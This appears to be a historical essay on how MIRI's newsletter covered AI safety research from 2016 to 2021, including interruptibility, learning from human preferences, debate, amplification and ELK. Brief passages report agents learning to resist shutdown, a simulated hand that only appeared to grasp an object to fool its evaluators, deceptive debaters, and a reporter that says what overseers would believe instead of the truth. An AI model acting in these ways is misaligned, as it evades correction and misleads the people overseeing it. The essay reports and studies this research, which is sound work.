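The result depends on two conditions. The robot must be uncertain about *U*, since a robot already certain of it gains nothing by waiting. The owner must also be a fairly good judge. In the example, if she chooses wrongly more than 40% of the time, the robot does better to act without her. Bensinger's summary, that corrigibility is "closely tied" to the agent's uncertainty about its goals, includes only the first condition. Ryan Carey, who had joined MIRI as an assistant research fellow in September 2016, later objected that if the designers have given the robot a badly mistaken picture of human values, for instance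 one that rules out the truth from the start, it may ignore the switch while believing that it is helping.

Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, took a different approach to the same problem. A learning agent that loses reward whenever someone interrupts it may learn to disable the button. They looked for learning rules that would not teach an agent to resist interruption, and proved that one common algorithm, Q-learning, already has this property. Q-learning judges an action by the best that could follow it, not by what actually followed, so an interruption doesn't teach it to avoid the places where interruptions happen. Another algorithm, Sarsa, needs only a small change to have the same property. Hoskin valued the work but pointed out that it seemed to cover only interruptions during training, and would not stop an AI from predicting an interruption and trying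 to prevent it.

### One line on human preferences

The item in the July 2017 issue reads, in full, "A collaboration between DeepMind and OpenAI: 'Learning from Human Preferences'". It is the third of six items, between a post on corrigibility and a paper on a new type of neural network.

The paper starts from the difficulty that people often can't write down a reward for what they want, but can recognize it when they see it. The method has three steps, which run as a loop:

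1. An agent tries things out, and a person watches pairs of short video clips of its behavior and picks the better one in each pair.
2. A second program, the reward model, learns to give each moment of behavior a score that fits those choices. If the scores in clip A add up to *a* and those in clip B to *b*, the model's predicted chance that the person prefers A is e^*a* / (e^*a* + e^*b*). A lead of one point means a chance of about 73%. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions match the choices as closely as possible.
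3. The agent practices to get the highest score from the reward model. Its new behavior supplies new clips, and the person compares those.

The researchers taught a simulated robot to do a backflip without a hand-written reward, using about 900 comparisons that took less than an hour of someone's time. They also ran into reward hacking. A simulated hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hover between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it.

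Researchers later replaced the video clips with pairs of written answers, and the method became known as reinforcement learning from human feedback. OpenAI used it to train ChatGPT, and other companies used it on their own chatbots. This paper probably had more effect on the AI that people went on to use than anything else Bensinger linked in these two and a half years. It would be unfair to expect him to have foreseen that in July 2017, and a historian can learn very little from the length of an item about how much its subject would matter.

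### People, governments and Asilomar

Bensinger didn't name the paper's authors, but regular readers would have known two of them. He had been linking Paul Christiano's posts since at least November 2015, and *MIRI's June 2016 Newsletter* (Future of Life Institute, 2016) records that Christiano had joined OpenAI as an intern. The December 2016 issue reported that Jan Leike of FHI and Victoria Krakovna, a co-founder of FLI, were joining DeepMind's safety team. By February 2017, Leike was also a research adviser to MIRI, according to the Future of Life Institute's copy of that month's issue. Krakovna's move was in line with her career advice, which Bensinger had linked in February 2016.

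These connections are easy to miss in a text search because the spelling of names varies. Krakovna's first name is "Victoria" in one issue and "Viktoriya" in several others. Hadfield-Menell is spelled "Hadfield-Mennell" in July 2016 and "Hadfield-Manell" in December.

The newsletter followed the White House consultation of 2016 from beginning to end, but split its coverage between two sections. "News and links" carried the announcement of public workshops in May and the request for comments, due by July 22. "General updates" covered MIRI's attendance at the workshop on safety and control, then its own submission and the outcome. In November, Bensinger called it "a major development" that President Obama and a White House report had discussed Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, open problems in AI safety and the possibility of an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself.

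Hoskin lets readers check how much MIRI contributed. The White House report mentioned "Concrete Problems" and the open letter from Puerto Rico, but not MIRI's submission. He didn't think this proved much about its influence, and officials can indeed read a document without citing it.

Britain's Parliament held a similar inquiry. Future of Life Institute's *MIRI's April AI News and Other Updates* (2016) covers the call for evidence, the June issue covers oral testimony from FHI's Owen Cotton-Barratt, and the November issue covers a report that cites recent AI safety work.

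The Asilomar conference of January 2017 takes up much of the February issue. FLI had invited AI researchers and others to the conference center in California, and the meeting produced 23 principles for AI development. MIRI reported that the principles included cautions about arms races, misaligned values, self-improving systems and superintelligence, and that its staff and "a number of top AI researchers" had signed them. Soares sat on a panel about technical safety and had an exchange with Yann LeCun, the head of Facebook's AI research group.

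Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), wrote in the *FLI 2017 Annual Report* (2018) that the principles "had real teeth". He meant that they explicitly mentioned superintelligence and existential risk, and that leading researchers signed them anyway. That was new, but nobody could enforce the principles, so "teeth" is an odd word for them. The superintelligence panel is perhaps better evidence of how far the field had come. Two of the organizations in Bensinger's list of speakers and their affiliations, OpenAI and CHAI, did not exist when FLI met in Puerto Rico two years earlier.

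The February issue also has evidence against MIRI's views. JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US Department of Defense, had reported that claims of existential threats from AI "seem at best uninformed", and Bensinger quoted this right after a friendlier passage from the World Economic Forum. In another item, Sarah Constantin, a data scientist, argued that deep learning had broken the trend in image and speech recognition but not in strategy games. A year earlier, Bensinger had called AlphaGo's first big win a major break from trend. He didn't mention that her conclusion conflicted with his, so anyone quoting his 2016 judgment should quote hers as well.

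### Testing the coverage against Hoskin

Hoskin's review ends with the five papers he considered the most valuable of 2016. All five are in the newsletter.

| Paper | Issue | Heading | Link to MIRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parametric Bounded Löb | April 2016 | Research updates | MIRI paper |
| Safely Interruptible Agents | June 2016 | Research updates | Armstrong also worked with MIRI |
| Grain of Truth | July 2016 | Research updates | MIRI co-authors |
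| Concrete Problems in AI Safety | July 2016 | News and links | None |
| Logical Induction | October 2016 | Lead item | MIRI paper |

This is less impressive than it looks, because MIRI had a share in four of the five papers and was almost certain to announce its own work. Only "Concrete Problems" tests whether Bensinger noticed good work elsewhere, and he would have had trouble missing it because Google, OpenAI and the press all promoted it. Hoskin wasn't a complete outsider either. He had once been an intern at MIRI and showed it a draft of his review, and MIRI linked to the finished version in its December issue.

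Papers further down Hoskin's review make a harder test. He also spoke well of six that had no obvious tie to MIRI, and four of them appear in "News and links":

- a paper from FHI on learning what people want when they are ignorant or inconsistent (January 2016)
- Bostrom's paper on openness in AI development (April)
- "The AGI Containment Problem", on how to confine a dangerous AI (May)
- a model of the paths to an AI catastrophe, by Anthony Barrett and Seth Baum (May).

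The other two don't appear in any of the twelve lists for 2016. One is Baum's paper on how to promote safe AI without alienating the people who build it, which Hoskin said had significantly informed his thinking. The other, by Jacob Steinhardt and two co-authors, is about getting useful work out of unreliable contributors, and FLI's grant program had supported it. Six papers are too few for a reliable rate, and Hoskin didn't rank them, but missing two of six seems believable for one person's monthly list.

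For 2017, Hoskin's favorite was possibly the paper on human preferences, the one that got a single line.

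## Following the field through "News and links", 2018 to 2021

Learning from human preferences works as long as a person can tell which of two results is better. People can do that for backflips, but not reliably for long proofs or economic plans. In 2018 researchers at OpenAI published two proposals, debate and iterated amplification, for extending human judgment to such work.

### Debate and amplification

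Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei published *AI safety via debate* on May 2, 2018. In the method they described, two AI systems receive the same question and take turns making short statements about it. A human judge picks the one that gave the most true and useful information, and training rewards the winner and penalizes the loser. Each debater attacks the weakest step in the other's argument, so the judge only has to check one small claim instead of the whole argument. In complexity theory terms, a judge working alone can settle questions in the class NP, whose answers are quick to verify. With perfect play, debate can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, which probably includes much harder problems than NP does.

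This depends on lies being harder to defend than to expose. In the paper's small experiment, a program acting as judge had to recognize a handwritten digit from six pixels, and two debaters who could see the whole image took turns choosing which pixels to reveal. The judge's accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9%. But the debaters could only choose misleading pixels, not lie about them, so the experiment provides little evidence about false statements. According to Shah (2018), in *The Alignment Newsletter #6*, a writer called Vaniver became more optimistic after playing several debate games online, but still worried that debate might work only on toy examples.

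The newsletter's December 2020 issue quotes Beth Barnes of OpenAI on a more specific problem. Barnes had explained the method to a Cambridge audience in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018). A dishonest debater can build an argument with so many steps that neither side can find the faulty one. The honest debater may know that the conclusion is wrong but can't say where the argument fails, and a step picked at random will nearly always be sound. MIRI added no comment, but the quotation is long enough for a reader to learn what had gone wrong.

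Iterated amplification builds up a model in rounds:

1. A person takes a hard question, splits it into easier ones, gives those to copies of the current model and combines the answers.
2. Training produces a new model that gives the combined answer directly, without the person's help.
3. The person starts again with copies of the new model, and can now take on harder questions.

Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Amodei tested this on five artificial problems, such as finding the shortest path through a network, with a simple program standing in for the person. The models learned to solve the problems without ever seeing a correct answer to a hard case. But these problems divide easily into smaller ones, and it is less clear that a question about the wisdom of a policy does. Small mistakes in one round could also grow in the next.

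MIRI listed "Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts" in the November 2018 issue, about five weeks after the paper appeared. It was the last of four items, below a new section of the news site Vox and a survey of hiring needs. Bensinger used the title of OpenAI's announcement, "Learning Complex Goals with Iterated Amplification", so a search for the paper's title would miss the entry.

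### The Alignment Forum in two newsletters

MIRI's *October 2018 Newsletter* (2018) led with the opening of the AI Alignment Forum and went out on launch day, October 29. The site replaced MIRI's Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum, which dated from about 2015. According to EA Forum's *AI Alignment Forum*, the site's founders wanted a hub where established researchers could exchange ideas and new ones could get started. A test version had been open since July 10. MIRI had an obvious interest in the launch, and its blog also carried a guest post about it by Oliver Habryka, LessWrong's lead developer.

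Rohin Shah covered the same launch about a week later in *Alignment Newsletter #31*. He had started the weekly newsletter that year as a PhD student at Berkeley, and in it he summarized new research and gave his opinion separately. He explained that only members could post on the forum, but that everything also appeared on LessWrong, where anyone could comment. He listed three series of posts planned for the opening weeks, on embedded agency, iterated amplification and value learning, the last of which he was putting together himself. Bensinger mentioned only the embedded agency series, which was MIRI's.

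So Bensinger's coverage was faster but less complete than Shah's. The four items in his October list were DeepMind's new safety blog, a podcast on moral uncertainty, a Google Brain contest and a job board with openings at FHI and Cambridge. Someone looking for work in the field would have found the list more useful than a summary of papers.

### GPT-2, a book and a think tank

In a spring 2018 issue, MIRI quoted a prediction from OpenAI's new charter that "safety and security concerns" would reduce the company's traditional publishing. Ten months later, on February 14, 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) that could continue a piece of text for several convincing paragraphs. OpenAI released only a much smaller version at first, then larger ones in May and August, and the full model on November 5.

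MIRI's *February 2019 Newsletter* came out eleven days after OpenAI announced GPT-2 and doesn't mention it. Bensinger's two items were Eric Drexler's book-length proposal for AI safety, with a link to Shah's discussion of it, and a collection of other posts. Shah covered GPT-2 before the end of the month.

GPT-2 then came first in the March issue, where MIRI said it showed "meaningful progress on a wide variety of language tasks". Bensinger quoted at length OpenAI's reasons for delaying the full release, which were that people might use the model to produce deceptive or abusive text in bulk and that a delay would give researchers time to discuss this. He also linked three other commentaries and a *Verge* article that compared OpenAI's caution with MIRI's own nondisclosure policy. The parallel with MIRI's policy may help explain the length of the entry.

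MIRI's *February 2020 Newsletter* (2020) returned to the subject, quoting a paper by Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe. They warned AI researchers against copying the disclosure rules of computer security. A software company can often patch a flaw within weeks and send the fix out automatically, but some technologies have no easy defense, and in those cases publication helps attackers more. MIRI's *November 2019 Newsletter* (2019) opens "News and links" with an article calling for publication norms, but doesn't mention the full release of GPT-2 twenty days earlier.

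The second of that issue's four items is Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible*, which had been out for nearly seven weeks. Russell argued that the standard way of building AI, in which people give a machine a fixed objective, becomes dangerous as machines get more capable. He proposed instead a machine that starts out unsure what people want, the same idea behind the off-switch game. Bensinger described the book only through others. He said Shah's review did "an excellent job" of placing Russell's views within the field, and he reproduced a passage in which Russell put the chance of controlling a superintelligent black box at roughly zero. MIRI agreed with that passage more readily than with Russell's proposal, so the passage is not a neutral sample of the book.

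The last of Bensinger's five items in March 2019 was Open Philanthropy's $55 million grant, its largest to date, to launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank in Washington and the year's most expensive new institution. The grant was about ten times Open Philanthropy's 2016 award to CHAI and 26 times the grant MIRI announced a month later. The EA Newsletter (2019) reported the CSET grant on March 7 and named the center's head, Jason Matheny, a former director of IARPA, the US intelligence services' research agency. Bensinger did not mention Matheny but linked to CSET's job openings.

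### 2020, with and without the heading

Anyone searching only under "News and links" would miss GPT-3, the biggest AI story of 2020. The heading was missing in February, when Bensinger mixed outside news into "Updates" and added "Links from the research team", a set of anonymous comments by MIRI researchers on other people's posts. It was still missing in MIRI's *March 2020 Newsletter* (2020) and in the June issue, where MIRI listed GPT-3 fourth of five items under "Other updates".

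OpenAI had published the GPT-3 paper on May 28, so the entry was at most about a month late. The model had 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as Microsoft's Turing-NLG, which Bensinger had listed in March. A user could put a few examples of a task into the text, and GPT-3 would often continue the pattern without further training. Bensinger quoted the independent writer Gwern Branwen, who called GPT-3 "terrifying" because it was small and crude compared with what was possible, and because "the scaling curves still are not bending". In *May 2020 News*, Gwern (2020) discussed what the result meant for larger models. The quotation was a good choice, because over the next few years companies made language models much more capable largely by making them bigger.

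MIRI's March issue and an issue of Shah's newsletter both came out on April 1, 2020. Shah (2020), in *The Precipice we're standing at*, led with *The Precipice*, a new book by the philosopher Toby Ord. Ord's employer, FHI (2020), listed the book among its work that quarter. Bensinger's issue includes advice on COVID-19, a proposal for AI firms to give away extreme profits, and an essay on Cortés and Pizarro as precedents for an AI takeover. It doesn't list Ord's book, and neither do the June and July issues.

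The book's best-known page is a table of Ord's estimates for the next hundred years:

| Source of existential catastrophe | Ord's estimate |
|---|---|
| AI that is not aligned with human values | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| All natural risks together | 1 in 10,000 |
| Total, including risks not listed here | 1 in 6 |

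Ord offered these as rough judgments that could easily be three times too high or too low. His definition of existential catastrophe includes a collapse from which civilization never recovers, even if some people survive. The podcast description for *Toby Ord on existential risk, Donald Trump, and thinking in probabilities* (2020) mistakenly gives 1 in 6 as the chance of complete extinction. FHI closed in April 2024, according to LessWrong's *Organization Updates*.

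A year later, Bensinger surveyed people working on long-term AI risk. In the June 2021 issue, MIRI reported that 44 people had put the chance of existential catastrophe from AI systems not doing what their deployers intended at about 40% on average, with a median of 30%. Both figures are at least three times Ord's estimate for AI. MIRI wrote that Bensinger "asked 44 people", but he had sent the survey to about 117 people, of whom 44 replied. Those most worried may have been more likely to reply.

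### Cotra's forecast

Other forecasters tried to estimate when transformative AI would arrive, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Ajeya Cotra posted the most detailed attempt on September 18, 2020. She estimated how much computation it would take to train such an AI using several biological comparisons, ranging from the computation a brain performs over one childhood to the computation all nervous systems performed over the course of evolution. She then projected how much computation the largest project could afford each year, allowing for cheaper hardware, bigger budgets and more efficient algorithms. She weighted the comparisons by how plausible she found them and calculated the probability that the largest project could afford enough computation by any given year. That probability passed 50% around 2050.

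In *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), Cotra asked readers not to share the key graphics widely on social media, because the report might contain errors and didn't represent Open Philanthropy's official view. She went through the model part by part in *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), an episode of AXRP, a podcast whose launch Bensinger had announced in December 2020.

One of the inputs was a report by Carlsmith on how much computation it takes to match a human brain. The newsletter mentioned it in August 2021, eleven months after Open Philanthropy published it. Carlsmith gave a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second, which appears as "1013–1017" in a stored copy of the issue that lost the superscripts.

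MIRI gave the case against Cotra's method more prominence. In December 2021 it listed Yudkowsky's "Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works" below the lead stories. Yudkowsky argued that people will probably build powerful AI by methods nobody has yet found, which may use computation so differently from brains that comparing the two is uninformative. Bensinger also linked a reply from Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, who said he used Cotra's report as a loose bound and expected it to err on the late side. In February 2022 MIRI added Scott Alexander's review of the dispute, "A Trick That Might Or Might Not Work".

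### Three organizations in 2021

Christiano and Amodei, who had worked on both debate and amplification, each started an organization in 2021. *Announcing the alignment research center* (Christiano, 2021) introduced ARC on April 27 as a nonprofit researching "intent alignment", or getting AI to try to do what people want. About three weeks later, MIRI's newsletter listed ARC last of six items and called it Christiano's "focus going forward". In 2024 the US AI Safety Institute made Christiano its head of AI safety, as MIRI later reported.

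Anthropic announced its plans in late May and was the first of two items in the June issue, published on July 1. Bensinger wrote that Dario and Daniela Amodei, "formerly at OpenAI", had launched it to make large AI systems "steerable, interpretable, and robust". His description doesn't convey the size of the split from OpenAI. According to an extract in Scene Wiki, an index of Alexander's blog, the blog had reported in May that most of OpenAI's top alignment researchers had left. Bensinger also didn't mention that Anthropic had raised $124 million in a round led by Jaan Tallinn. By November 2026 the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and the Future of Life Institute headlined its newsletter that month "What Anthropic's IPO reveals".

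MIRI welcomed Redwood Research much more warmly. The *August 2021 Newsletter* (2021) put it first of six items, with a job advertisement and a paragraph of praise from Soares. He called Redwood "among the very best places" for alignment research using machine learning, and thought he might work with it himself one day. He was partly vouching for a former colleague, since Shlegeris, one of Redwood's three leaders, had been a MIRI researcher. Redwood was the lead story again in October, by which time it had ten staff. It later became known for work on AI control, which looks for ways to use an AI system safely even if it is trying to cause harm.

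The new organizations were also connected through Karnofsky. He and Christiano sat on Redwood's board. In Cold Takes' *AI alignment research links*, he promoted an ARC contest and referred to Anthropic as a lab that his wife Daniela had co-founded. Bensinger listed Karnofsky's career guide in August and his essays on "the most important century" in September, but did not mention these ties. The newsletter's three separate entries can therefore look like independent growth, although the same few people were behind much of it.

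### ARC's missing report

ARC published its first major report, on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), on December 14, 2021. In the report's example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault while a person watches through a camera. The AI has learned to predict what the camera will show. If thieves put a picture of the diamond in front of the lens, the footage looks fine, though the AI may have worked out that the diamond is gone. The person would like to ask the AI whether the diamond is still there.

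One could train a part of the AI, the reporter, to answer such questions, using cases where people know the truth. But two different reporters would score perfectly. One would answer with what the AI knows, and the other with what a person watching the footage would believe. Their answers match in every case that people can check but differ when the footage is misleading, which is when the answer matters. ELK is the problem of finding a training method that reliably produces the honest reporter. The report tests each proposal by looking for a case where it would fail, and ends without a solution.

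The Alignment Research Center, which then had two researchers, recommended the ELK report in *ARC is hiring alignment theory researchers* as probably the best way to understand its work. The December issue of MIRI's newsletter came out seventeen days after the report but didn't list it under "News and links". The two items there were Wentworth's guide to independent research and a summer fellowship, both about ways into the field. The February 2022 issue has three outside items, on DeepMind's AlphaCode, Sam Bankman-Fried's Future Fund and a new company founded by Stuart Armstrong, but none on ELK. MIRI may have recorded the report in another 2022 issue before the newsletter paused that July.

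### The length of the lists

The December 2021 issue has only two items, but a count of the bulleted items in fifteen issues doesn't show a long decline leading up to it.

| Year | Items under "News and links" | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | January 6, spring 2, October 4, November 4 | 4.0 |
| 2019 | February 2, March 5, November 4 | 3.7 |
| 2020 | July 6, November 7, December 8 | 7.0 |
| 2021 | May 6, June 2, August 6, September 3, December 2 | 3.8 |

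Most of the lists had fewer than the seven items of February 2016, but they grew again after the heading returned in MIRI's *July 2020 Newsletter* (2020). Comparing one issue a year can suggest growth or decline, depending on the issues chosen. The November lists went from four items in 2018 to seven in 2020, and the December lists from eight in 2020 to two in 2021. The number of items is also a poor measure of the number of links, since one item in March 2019 covers posts by six people.

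Bensinger gave no reason for dropping the heading in early 2020 or for the short lists of 2021. He may have felt less need to cover research once Shah was doing it every week. He knew Shah's newsletter, since he commented on *Alignment Newsletter #13* (2018) and often linked to Shah's reviews. But this is an inference, and the long lists of late 2020 count against it, because Shah was still publishing then. A simpler explanation for December 2021 is that MIRI had eight chat logs of its own to announce.

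Shah did explain his own slowdown. When he returned from a long break in the summer of 2022, he wrote that he had been busy and "a bit tired of writing" the newsletter, which had more than 2,600 subscribers by that May, according to EA Forum's *Alignment Newsletter*. The last issue listed in *Alignment Newsletter Podcast* is from July 21, 2022. MIRI's newsletter went on break the same month, according to its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), so neither newsletter was coming out when OpenAI released ChatGPT that November.
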